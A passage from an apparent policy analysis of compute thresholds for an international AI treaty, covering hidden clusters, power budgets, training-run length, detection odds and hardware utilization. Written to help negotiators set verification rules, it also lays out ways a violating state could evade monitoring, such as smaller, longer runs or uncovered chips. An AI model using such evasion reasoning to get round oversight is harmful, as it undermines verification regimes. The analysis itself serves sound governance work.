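| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Koopmanschap and Barten | Scher and colleagues | Per-chip threshold (trillion FLOP/s) |
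|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | detectable, difficult to conceal | easy to find | 16 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | mostly detectable | probably fairly easy | 161 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | much harder to detect | unclear | 1,608 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | no distinctive outward sign | quite difficult below this size | 16,075 |

An appendix to the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a timetable based on these judgments. Governments would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. These deadlines are close to the times that clusters of these sizes would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, which are 1.2 days, 11.7 days, 117 days and two years under the appendix's assumptions. A cluster that inspectors find a month late may therefore already have reached 10^24 FLOP.

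Most of the judgments in the table assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined state could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The worked example uses 10,000, which is at the lenient end of that range. The detection limit also applies to each site separately, whereas N counts every chip that contributes to the run.

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider satellite images only a supplement, because a capable state could get around them. They have more confidence in whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence agencies, which all depend on how many people would have to keep a secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. These lists probably leave out the staff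 who build and maintain the data centers.

The number of people involved doesn't depend on the speed of the chips, so these methods are valuable for finding clusters of uncovered chips. But Baker and colleagues were considering projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they call the methods' effectiveness unclear even for those. A run of 10^25 FLOP uses about half as much compute as GPT-4's training run, and a smaller team could probably manage it, especially as AI takes over more of the engineering.

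### Chips without a known owner

Sales records put a rough limit on how many AI chips could be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. However, Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only 15% of the total, so most chips with a known owner still have no known location.

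Other estimates differ severalfold. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a proposed deal between the United States and China. In an estimate it cites, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Applied to 20.2 million, that would leave about 300,000 undetected. In the comments on a related post, *Additional research for Plan A*, the median estimate for a secret project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents before any allowance for detection. Much of the difference is probably because the plan is set some years ahead, when there will be many more chips.

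Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips evade current export rules. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Epoch AI estimated the total with simulations based on indictments and investigative journalism. Its *Geopolitics of AI* gives the low end of the range as 290,000, presumably in H100-equivalents. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 per H100, the price that Scher and colleagues' figures imply, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for around 100,000 chips.

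None of these numbers is suitable as N, because they count fast chips, which a treaty would cover anyway. The slower chips that determine the threshold are mostly absent from these estimates. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* describes Epoch AI's total as about 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. NVIDIA launched the V100 in 2017 and its successor in 2020, so most V100s must have been sold before the count begins. Also, if the 20.2 million are H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, a million untraced ones could be 440,000 B200s or more than 3 million A100s. No comparable figure exists for V100s, gaming cards and server processors, so monitors would have to rely on what they can detect from outside the building.

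### A power budget instead of a chip count

The amount of cooling equipment depends on how much heat the chips produce, and therefore on how much power they draw, and the building has to be large enough for all the machinery. None of this depends directly on chip speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of what monitors would notice, especially for weaker chips. For example, 10,000 V100s draw only about 3 MW, not counting the rest of the servers, so a violator who can hide 10 MW could hide many more than 10,000.

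It makes more sense to fix the power, P, that a violator could use without detection. A cluster that draws P watts for T seconds uses P × T joules of energy. Multiplying this by the operations that a chip performs per joule at its rated speed, and then by utilization and scaling efficiency, gives the size of the training run. Setting that equal to the cap C gives

required FLOP per joule = C / (P × T × u × e)

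A watt is one joule per second, so a chip's FLOP per joule is its rated speed divided by its power. For 10 MW, 180 days, 40% utilization, no coordination losses and a cap of 10^25 FLOP,

10^25 / (10^7 × 15,552,000 × 0.4) ≈ 1.61 × 10^11

or about 161 billion FLOP per joule. A treaty would have to cover any chip at or above this efficiency.

The digits match those of the earlier threshold of 161 trillion FLOP/s because 10 MW divided among 10,000 chips is 1,000 watts each. Fixing the count amounted to assuming that every chip needs a kilowatt, which is roughly right for an H100 and its share of a server but much too high for a V100.

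NVIDIA rates the V100 at 300 watts. At 125 trillion FLOP/s, it performs about 417 billion operations per joule, more than two and a half times the required number. Ten megawatts would power about 33,000 V100s, which would perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 180 days. The treaty should therefore cover the V100, but a threshold based on a fixed count of 10,000 chips would exclude it, because 125 trillion FLOP/s is below that threshold of 161 trillion.

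The calculation so far counts only the power used by the chips, but servers also need power for their CPUs, memory, fans and network connections. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s consume about 130 MW, or 1,300 watts for each 700-watt chip. If V100 servers have the same proportion of overhead, each V100 accounts for 557 watts and performs 224 billion operations per joule. About 18,000 would fit within 10 MW, and they could still complete a run of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

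Whether cooling counts toward the 10 MW depends on how monitors measure it. The heat a data center must remove comes mainly from its servers, so a limit based on satellite images is roughly a limit on server power. An electricity meter also counts the chillers' power. The last column of the table assumes that cooling adds 30%. The power ratings come from the manufacturers, and applying the H100's server overhead to every chip is a simplification.

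| Chip | Rated speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Rated power (watts) | Billion FLOP per joule, chip alone | With server overhead | With servers and cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 21 | 300 | 70 | 38 | 29 |
| Xeon 8480+ | about 115 | 350 | 329 | 177 | 136 |
| V100 | 125 | 300 | 417 | 224 | 173 |
| RTX 4090 | 165 | 450 | 367 | 197 | 152 |
| A100 | 312 | 400 | 780 | 420 | 323 |
| H100 SXM | 989 | 700 | 1,413 | 761 | 585 |
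| B200 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 1,212 | 932 |

The V100 stays above 161 billion FLOP/s per watt in all three columns. It would fall below that only if the facility used more than 778 watts per chip, which is 2.6 times the chip's rated power. The two thresholds disagree in the opposite direction for the RTX 4090, which just exceeds the fixed-count threshold of 161 trillion FLOP/s but falls short of the required efficiency when cooling is included. The Xeon also crosses the efficiency threshold, but its result is the least certain because a CPU doesn't need another processor to host it, so its overhead is probably smaller.

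*Verification methods for international AI agreements* refers to a direct relationship between energy consumption and FLOP/s. That relationship roughly holds for any one chip, but the most efficient chip in the table performs 32 times as many operations per joule as the least efficient. An inspector who knows a building's power consumption, but not which chips it contains, can therefore tell little about the largest model it could train.

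The number of H100-equivalents that a megawatt can run also rises as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data center in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100-equivalent would fall from about 1,190 watts to 437. At those rates, a 10 MW site could hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and 22,900 in 2028. A detection limit converted from megawatts to H100-equivalents today would therefore be out of date by 2028, even though the limit in megawatts would still be valid.

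A fixed speed threshold has a related weakness, because it ignores energy efficiency. Suppose a manufacturer built a chip with a speed of 160 trillion FLOP/s and the efficiency of a B200. The chip would be just slow enough to escape the fixed-count threshold, but 10 MW of these chips, including server overhead, could perform 7.5 × 10^25 operations in 180 days.

They couldn't look only at efficiency either. A phone processor that performs 2 trillion FLOP/s on 5 watts would have an efficiency of 400 billion FLOP per joule, well over the efficiency threshold, so phones would have to be registered even though a violator would need two million such processors to use up 10 MW. It would be better to estimate N separately for each type of chip, as the smaller of the number that would fit within the undetected power budget and the number a violator could realistically acquire and connect. For the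 V100, the power budget allows about 18,000 chips, which lowers the speed threshold to 90 trillion FLOP/s. The V100 would then be exempt only if there were good reason to think that nobody could collect more than about 12,900 of them.

### Supercomputers and other known machines

National supercomputers can contain far more than 10,000 chips, and governments usually announce where they are. Summit, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2018 to 2024, had 27,648 V100s. At 40% utilization, it would have reached 10^25 FLOP in 84 days. A treaty with a threshold of 161 trillion FLOP/s, and no other rule about hardware, would not have covered any of its chips.

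Japan's Fugaku has no GPUs. It has 158,976 processors, each with a 16-bit speed of about 13.5 trillion FLOP/s, and on the same assumptions it would need 135 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, though such a machine might not reach 40% utilization in training. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) counts 14 national supercomputing centers in China in 2023, along with 633 hyperscale and large data centers.

If negotiators included these machines in N, the threshold would be unworkably low. For a cap of 10^25, the formula gives 58 trillion FLOP/s with Summit's 27,648 chips. With Fugaku's processors it gives 10 trillion FLOP/s, so the treaty would have to cover ordinary server CPUs worldwide to account for one supercomputer.

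A rule about clusters handles the chips in supercomputers with much less effort. Scher and colleagues include "every supercomputer" in their examples of covered chip clusters, so inspectors would monitor the machine however fast or slow its individual chips are. Negotiators could then leave those chips out of N, provided that inspectors can tell what the machine is doing. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task from finding hidden clusters. They observe that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, since a violator will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection.

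*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in known data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require special-purpose verification hardware in each data center, and a separate facility that both sides trust to check the results without exposing private information.

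Supercomputers may be harder to check than AI data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that older and general-purpose chips lack the built-in security features that some verification methods need, and that it is still unclear whether external devices could always make up for this. A machine's declared purpose can also make a false report more believable. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be suspicious if an AI company reports spending a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations, but the same report from a national weather center would seem normal. Some governments also use supercomputers to simulate nuclear weapons and would be very unlikely to let a rival re-run a sample of that work.

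Any computing time that inspectors can't account for has to be added back to N. Baker and colleagues warn that a small violation at known sites and another at hidden ones could add up to a large one, so they suggest a lower limit for each, such as half the overall limit. On a machine as large as Fugaku, even a small gap in the records matters. One-tenth of its time is equivalent to about 15,900 processors running continuously. At 40% utilization, they would reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 135 days. To rule out such a run over 180 days, inspectors would have to account for at least 92.5% of the machine's time.

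## How long a secret training run could last

A violator who can't hide more chips can run the same ones for longer. The run duration, T, multiplies N in the formula, so doubling either one halves the per-chip threshold. The worked example assumes 180 days and a cap of 10^25 FLOP, which gives a threshold of 161 trillion FLOP/s. At 90 days the threshold would be 322 trillion, and the treaty would not need to cover the A100. At 360 days it would be 80 trillion, and the treaty would need to cover both the V100 and the Xeon.

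The formula puts no upper limit on the training time T. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each running at only 4 trillion FLOP/s, could reach the same cap in 20 years. Negotiators need some reason to rule out runs of that length. The usual ones are that the model would be obsolete before it was finished and that somebody would have noticed the project by then.

### When it pays to wait

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the argument about obsolescence. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline, D, who has to choose a date, S, on which to buy chips and start training. An early start leaves more time, but a later start buys faster chips for the same money. If the speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, from H₀ today, the run performs

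H₀ × e^(g × S) × (D − S)

operations per dollar. A short delay raises the speed by a fraction g times the delay, and it shortens the remaining time by the length of the delay. The gain outweighs the loss as long as more than 1/g remains before the deadline, so the best run lasts exactly 1/g. Anyone who trains for longer will lose to a rival who waited.

Better algorithms and growing budgets are further reasons to wait, and their growth rates add to the first:

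T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H is the growth rate of chip performance per dollar, g_S of algorithmic efficiency ("software") and g_I of investment. These are continuous rates, so each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Something that triples every year has a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.

With their 2022 estimates, Sevilla and colleagues found a limit of 3.6 years from hardware alone, 1.2 years with software added, and 6.5 months with all three. Progress has since sped up. If chip performance per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency threefold and spending 3.5-fold, the limit is

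1 / (0.315 + 1.099 + 1.253) ≈ 0.375 years

or about 4.5 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of current estimates updated in November 2026, has the same growth in spending but a higher figure for chips, 1.49-fold a year, which brings the limit down to 4.4 months. The uncertainty in the chip figure hardly matters: Epoch AI gives a range of 36% to 66% a year, and going from one end to the other changes the limit by about ten days. Algorithms matter more. The estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are mostly around three- or fourfold a year, but a range of two- to sixfold would put the limit anywhere from 5.1 months down to 3.5.

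It is debatable whether investment belongs in the sum, because a developer whose budget is growing can start now and add chips as the money comes in. For this reason Epoch AI leaves investment out of its update, which gives 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. The newer chip figure would reduce the estimate to 8.0 months.

In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer keeps buying chips but can't change the training method after the start. This gives a limit of 10.2 months with the 2022 rates, and solving their equation with the current rates gives about 6.1 months. The limit is shorter than when investment is left out because chips bought late in the run do much of the work but must use the old method. A reader of *The longest training run* on LessWrong objected that developers routinely save a run to disk and can resume it with an improved method. To the extent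 that this works, longer runs become worthwhile.

### A treaty that slows progress lengthens the run

All these rates are for an industry free to grow. A treaty would slow that growth, and some of the slowdown would be intended. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as hardware, and MIRI expects those controls to slow improvements in both algorithms and data quality.

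As an illustration, suppose that under a treaty chip performance per dollar improves by 10% a year, algorithms by 50% and funding by 5%. The limit becomes

1 / (0.095 + 0.405 + 0.049) ≈ 1.82 years

or about 665 days. With 10,000 chips at 40% utilization and a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the per-chip threshold falls from 211 trillion FLOP/s at the 4.5-month limit to 44 trillion. The V100, the RTX 4090 and the Xeon are all exempt at the first figure and covered at the second. By slowing progress, the treaty makes a longer run worth attempting and so lowers its own chip threshold. Drafters who took T from the industry's present growth rates would set the threshold nearly five times too high.

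A violator restricted to uncovered chips has even less reason to wait. New chips of that kind may be cheaper or use less power, but the treaty would cover any that were faster than the threshold. The limit in this example would rise to 2.2 years if waiting brought no better hardware, and there would be no limit if all other progress stopped too.

The argument is also weaker than it looks when applied to a state. A run becomes a poor use of money beyond a certain length, but a state could still break the cap with a wasteful three-year run. The state also has much less reason to worry that a rival will start later and finish first if the treaty is stopping most rivals from starting.

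### How long developers actually train

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post from a mentorship program that involved Epoch AI, tested the model against past training runs. Of 746 recorded runs, 95 had enough information for the test. The longest, in 2019, took 180 days. That exceeded the strictest version of the limit, which was 5.4 months when the post appeared, but not the other versions.

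But developers did not seem to make the trade-off the model describes. On average they trained on a chip that was two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved their performance per dollar, and there was no sign that longer runs used worse hardware. Members of EleutherAI, a research community that trains open models, said that new chips and methods were too hard to predict for anyone to plan around them. This is partly because hardware doesn't improve smoothly. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was almost flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, such as the B200. The post concludes with more than 95% confidence that the model doesn't describe how developers chose their run lengths, but it still considers the upper limits plausible.

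Sevilla replied in a comment that about a year should remain a rough upper bound while progress continues at its recent pace. Sevilla thought that in practice developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. A secret project has no release date or market share, so commercial run lengths are a poor guide to how long it would keep training.

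Those lengths are mostly between three weeks and three months. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts GPT-4's run at 90 to 100 days, and Sevilla gives up to 90 days for Meta's Llama 3. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a 560-billion-parameter model pre-trained within 30 days on tens of thousands of accelerators. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes a 2026 model pre-trained in 33 days on 2,048 NVIDIA B300 chips. The company could afford just over 30 days on those machines. With 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the 6 × P × D formula gives about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the run, enough to break the ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

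A smaller model, *EngGPT2* (2026), took 23 days on up to 512 A100s. Later stages of training added about 18 days but only about 8% more chip-hours, because most of that work used far fewer chips. This matters when taking T from a published schedule, because the formula assumes that the whole cluster is busy throughout.

Epoch AI estimates from 38 leading language models that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Its estimate is about 1.5-fold a year when counting from 2018. If the 1.4-fold trend continues, training times would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

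Developers with plenty of chips can avoid long runs. Lee calculates that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data center in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. A violator with a small cluster would have to train for much longer. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took 246 million H100-hours, although it doesn't give a duration and had to rely on vague company statements. That much work would take 103 days on 100,000 H100s and 2.8 years on 10,000.

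MIRI is right to call a 730-day run on 16 H100s unprecedentedly long, since it would last four times as long as the longest of the 95 runs. But if a treaty slowed progress as in the example above, 730 days would exceed the economic limit by only about two months, so a state might well consider the run worth trying. Whether the state could finish the run would depend on how quickly others discovered it.

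### The risk of discovery

Each additional month gives an employee another chance to talk and an intelligence service another chance to look in the right place. If the chance of discovery is the same every month, p, the chance of staying hidden for n months is

(1 − p)^n

which falls exponentially. At 5% a month, a violator has a 74% chance of finishing a six-month run unseen, a 54% chance for a year and a 29% chance for two years. The table repeats the calculation for other values of p, using 30-day months. The thresholds assume 10,000 chips, 40% utilization and a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

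| Run duration | Per-chip threshold (trillion FLOP/s) | Chance of staying hidden at 2% a month | At 5% a month | At 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 322 | 94% | 86% | 73% |
| 6 months | 161 | 89% | 74% | 53% |
| 12 months | 80 | 78% | 54% | 28% |
| 24 months | 40 | 62% | 29% | 8% |

Negotiators could use this to choose T. Suppose they believe that a state would go ahead only if it had at least an even chance of finishing. At 5% a month, the longest run it would attempt is

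ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 months

and the threshold is 71 trillion FLOP/s. If better intelligence raised the monthly chance to 10%, the longest run would drop to 6.6 months and the threshold would rise to 147 trillion, which would exempt the V100 and the Xeon. Money spent on looking for secret projects can therefore spare a treaty from regulating a good many ordinary chips.

Nobody has measured p for a secret training run, and it probably isn't constant. Delivering thousands of chips and hiring people to install them is conspicuous, but a cluster that has been running for a year may give outsiders little new to notice. If most of the risk of detection comes at the start, another year of training adds little to it, and the table overstates the risk for long runs.

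The monthly risk of detection also depends on the number of chips. Halving the cluster may cut the risk by more than half, because small sites lack the distinctive cooling equipment that reveals large ones. Suppose 10,000 chips run for six months at a 5% monthly risk, which gives about a 74% chance of finishing undetected. If risk were proportional to the number of chips, 5,000 chips running for a year would face a 2.5% monthly risk and have about the same chance. At a 1% monthly risk, their chance would rise to 89%. The required chip speed is the same for both clusters, because N × T hasn't changed. Negotiators who test only a large, quick cluster could miss the slower plan that a careful violator would prefer.

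For registered chips, the risk does stay nearly proportional, which is why Shavit found so little advantage in longer runs. Suppose a forbidden run would use a fraction b of the owner's chips, and inspectors sample s chips per round. If the owner takes k times as long and uses 1/k as many chips, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − b/k)^(k × s)

If an owner uses 20% of its chips for a secret training run, about ten samples give inspectors a 90% chance of catching it. If the owner instead uses a hundredth as many chips for 100 times as long, and inspectors keep sampling at the same rate, the chance is still 87%. Both figures assume that every chip in the run holds a stored trace of the model when inspectors reach it. Inspectors draw their samples from the register, so sampling doesn't shorten the run length T that negotiators should assume for a hidden cluster.

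## How much of a chip's rated speed training can use

Even a well-run cluster does much less arithmetic than its chips are rated for. The formula accounts for this with the utilization, u, which the worked example sets at 40%. Published figures range from 13% to a little over 50%, partly because developers calculate utilization differently.

### What utilization measures

Utilization compares the arithmetic that a model needed with the arithmetic that its chips could have done in the same time:

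u = (6 × P × D) / (N × r × T)

Model FLOPs utilization, u, is the share of a chip's rated speed that training uses. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, gives enough detail to calculate it for a recent run. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token, and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. This training required 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the threshold for the ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The run took 21.9 days on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, each with a 16-bit speed of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. At full speed, the chips would have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so u was about 13%.

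Reflection itself gives 21% for steady operation and 18% as an average over all training steps, including the slow ones after a restart. Neither figure includes the time when training was stopped. In the treaty formula, T runs from the start of training to the end, stoppages included, so the figure to use is 13%.

Other conventions differ more. For Google's TPU chips, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, divides only by the time when the model's operations were active, which leaves out idle time. Papers also use different rated speeds. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) derives 2,500 trillion FLOP/s for NVIDIA's GB200 from the specification of a full rack, about a tenth more than the usual rating of the B200. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists the RTX 3090 gaming card at 35.6 trillion FLOP/s,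 its speed without the matrix-multiplying circuits. The card is about twice as fast with them, so any percentage based on the lower rating comes out about twice as high.

The threshold depends strongly on u. In the worked example with a cap of 10^25 FLOP, Shavit's assumption of full use gives the strictest threshold for 16-bit training, 64 trillion FLOP/s. For any other u, the threshold is that figure divided by u. Lowering u from 50% to 20% raises the threshold from 129 trillion to 322 trillion FLOP/s. The RTX 4090, the A100 and Huawei's Ascend 800T A2, which *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) rates at 256 trillion, fall between those two values.

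### Where the rest of the speed goes

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and if it does little arithmetic with each number, its circuits sit idle. Huawei's Ascend chips have a lot of computing power for their memory and network bandwidth, according to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). Huawei's engineers therefore simulated different model designs and found that wider models, which do more arithmetic per number fetched, made better use of the hardware. A violator could do the same to choose a model that suits its chips.

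Chips also wait for each other's results. In Beam's training, a routine that rescales intermediate values took up so much of each chip that the routines for exchanging data couldn't start. Replacing the rescaling routine cut the time per step by 10%.

Failures also lower utilization. Beam's run restarted 103 times in three weeks. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step and another 34 minutes to regain 90% of normal speed. Only 77% of the total time went into steps that Reflection kept, partly because Reflection used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days. For the last fifth of the steps, Reflection relaunched the run with better failure detection and other fixes, and the share rose to 92%. At that share and the steady rate of 21%, utilization over the whole run would have been about 19% instead of 13% on the same chips.

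*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) provides further evidence of how much utilization depends on the engineers. On Frontier, an American supercomputer with AMD processors, an automated search for good settings for a 175-billion-parameter model reached about 22 trillion FLOP/s per processor, while the team's final recipe reached 69 trillion. Negotiators therefore have to guess how skilled a secret team would be.

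### Operations done twice

The backward pass of training needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and compute them again. If they recompute everything, each token takes eight operations per parameter instead of six.

These extra operations explain why some runs have two utilization figures. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on a simulator for AI hardware, cites both for PaLM, which Google trained on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. Utilization was 57.8% of the chips' rated speed with the extra operations counted and 46.2% without them.

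On a plain reading, recomputed operations count toward the cap, because Scher and colleagues base their definition of FLOP on "the number of mathematical operations done". A run estimated at 8 × 10^23 FLOP using 6 × P × D, which is within the supervised band, would then come to 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP with full recomputation and break the ban, even though the finished model would be the same.

PaLM's two utilization figures give per-chip thresholds of 139 trillion and 111 trillion FLOP/s. The rated speeds of the V100 and the Xeon fall between them. Recomputation doesn't improve the model a violator ends up with, so it makes more sense to use the model-based figure and to state in the treaty that repeated operations don't count toward the cap.

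The short formula can also undercount, because it leaves out most of the operations in attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others. Reflection puts the omission at about 2% for Beam, but it is much larger for small models. *ForgeTrain* (2026) finds that this step accounts for 15% of the operations in a model with a billion parameters and 27% in one with 130 million. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* counts 57.9 billion operations per token for a model with 8 billion parameters that reads 8,192 tokens at a time, while 6 × P gives only 48.2 billion. A developer near a limit could calculate either number in good faith.

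### Large runs on fast chips

The usual reference point is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 on 16,384 H100s. *MLSYSIM* cites a utilization of 38% to 43% for that run. PaLM's 46% is even older, from 2022, and was achieved on the TPU v4, which is several generations behind Google's current chips.

Beam's 21% in steady operation is well below the figures for Llama and PaLM, probably mostly because Beam is a sparse model and was trained on a faster chip. Llama and PaLM are dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Beam sends each token to a few of its 256 "experts", or sub-networks. The chips have to pass tokens around to reach these experts, and they do less arithmetic per transfer. A GB300 in Beam's run performed about 470 trillion useful operations per second, only 11% to 26% more than an H100 in Llama's, although its rating is 2.3 times as high.

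Longer inputs seem to lower utilization further. When Reflection continued training Beam on sequences of 32,000 tokens, utilization was 13.7%, and at 512,000 tokens it was 7.7%. Part of that drop occurs because Reflection leaves attention out of its count of operations, and attention makes up more of the work as sequences get longer.

Taking u from Beam's whole run would set the threshold at about 500 trillion FLOP/s and exempt the A100. That would be a mistake, because A100s have reached 51% of their rated speed in training a 70-billion-parameter model.

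### Training on slower hardware

Most of the evidence on slower or unusual hardware comes from speed tests that run only a few training steps. Dash and colleagues reached 38% of rated speed on Frontier with a model of 22 billion parameters, 36% with 175 billion and 32% with a trillion. They ran the trillion-parameter model for ten iterations. Their example of a full run, on 20 trillion tokens, would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the 3,072 processors in their largest test 20 years at the measured speed.

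They also report how many operations the hardware performed and say this closely matches the number the model needed. That is a little surprising, because their settings for the two larger models include recomputation, which normally makes the hardware perform more operations than the model needs. The true figures for those models may therefore be somewhat lower.

*Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024) describes training a family of scientific models, MatGPT, on Frontier, and *Democratizing AI* (2025) mentions another family trained there, FORGE. These runs show that models can be trained to completion on Frontier, but not that the machine can sustain 38% of its rated speed for months.

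The treaty also has to define what counts as one chip. Each AMD MI250X card in Frontier contains two processors, which Dash and colleagues count as separate GPUs, each rated at 191.5 trillion FLOP/s. The whole card is rated at 383 trillion, so a threshold of 322 trillion would cover the card if it counts as one chip but exempt both processors if they count as two.

Another speed test, in 2022, used BaGuaLu, a training system for a Chinese Sunway supercomputer. The system ran a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at about 10^18 FLOP/s on 96,000 processors, roughly a fifth of their 16-bit rating.

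The best example for CPUs is a completed model. Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024) describes a 13-billion-parameter language model that Japanese researchers trained from scratch on 380 billion tokens, using 13,824 of the Fugaku supercomputer's processors. They made matrix multiplication six times as fast and communication three times as fast. The run used 3 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to need supervision under Scher and colleagues' draft, even though each processor has only about 1% of an H100's rated speed. *CORTEX* (2024), which describes a brain simulator on the same machine, gives the processor's rated speed as 12.3 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, compared with 13.5 trillion at the chip's higher clock setting.

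The announcement doesn't give the length of the run, so nobody can derive u from it. At full 16-bit speed the processors would have needed two days. If they took a week, u was 29%, and if they took a month it was 7%.

Gaming cards can train at a surprisingly high share of their rated speed. *Asuka-FM* (2026) reports training an image generator in 149 hours on one RTX 4090, for about $49. The card reached 84 trillion FLOP/s, or 51% of its rating. An A40, an older data-center card with twice the memory, reached 44 trillion on the same work. *Asuka-FM* gives this as 27%, but that figure appears to be based on the RTX 4090's rating. Using the A40's own rating of about 150 trillion, it would be 30%.

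One card doesn't have to wait for any others, and the whole run came to perhaps 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a language model with about 2 billion parameters that its developers trained entirely on a cluster of RTX 5090 gaming cards, because these were cheaper for the job than data-center chips. The developers report a utilization of about 73%, but they measure it against a peak weighted by the number formats they used, so it isn't comparable with the 16-bit figures. Like the RTX 4090, these cards run at half speed when they add up results at 32 bits, and a lower rated speed makes a high percentage easier to reach. The cards have less memory than data-center chips and lack NVIDIA's fast links between GPUs, but that doesn't matter much for such a small model.

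### Shorter numbers

A chip can multiply numbers faster when they are stored in fewer bits, because shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, but they are also rounded more coarsely. The H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The B200 also has 4-bit circuits, which run at about 9,000 trillion operations per second, four times its 16-bit speed.

Neither gain raises a chip's total processing performance, which for the B200 is 36,000 at both 4 and 16 bits. But the draft's cap counts a low-precision operation the same as any other, so an H100 training at 8 bits adds operations toward the cap twice as fast as at 16 bits.

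The number format doesn't change the operation count for a given model, which is still 6 × P × D. A faster format lets a cluster reach that count sooner, or in the same time with slower chips. If 8-bit training doubled the speed of every chip, the threshold in the worked example would fall from 161 trillion to 80 trillion FLOP/s, still stated as a 16-bit rating. A fourfold gain from 4-bit training would lower it to 40 trillion.

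Real gains are smaller, because developers keep some operations in a longer format. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on software for training with consumer GPUs, reports about 39 billion operations per token at 8 bits and 4 billion at 16 for a model with 7 billion parameters. Even if the 8-bit part ran exactly twice as fast, the whole computation would run only 1.83 times as fast, which gives a threshold of 88 trillion. Smaller models gain less, since matrix multiplication makes up less of their work.

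Short formats also produce confusing percentages. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* deliberately divides the speed of 4-bit training by the chip's 16-bit peak, so the result measures how fast training goes, not how busy the 4-bit circuits are. A threshold stated as a 16-bit rating requires u to be calculated this way, so u can exceed 100%.

There is strong evidence that 8-bit training produces good models. In 2024 DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which Scher and colleagues put at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, largely in 8-bit arithmetic. The evidence for 4-bit training is thinner but encouraging. In 2025 NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly at 4 bits, and its accuracy came close to that of an 8-bit version. That run used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, not far below the draft's ban. Some developers still train at higher precision. Reflection trained Beam mainly at 16 bits,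 with 32 bits for the most sensitive steps, and uses the shorter formats to run the finished model. But negotiators should assume that a violator can train at 8 bits on any chip that supports it.

### One figure for every chip

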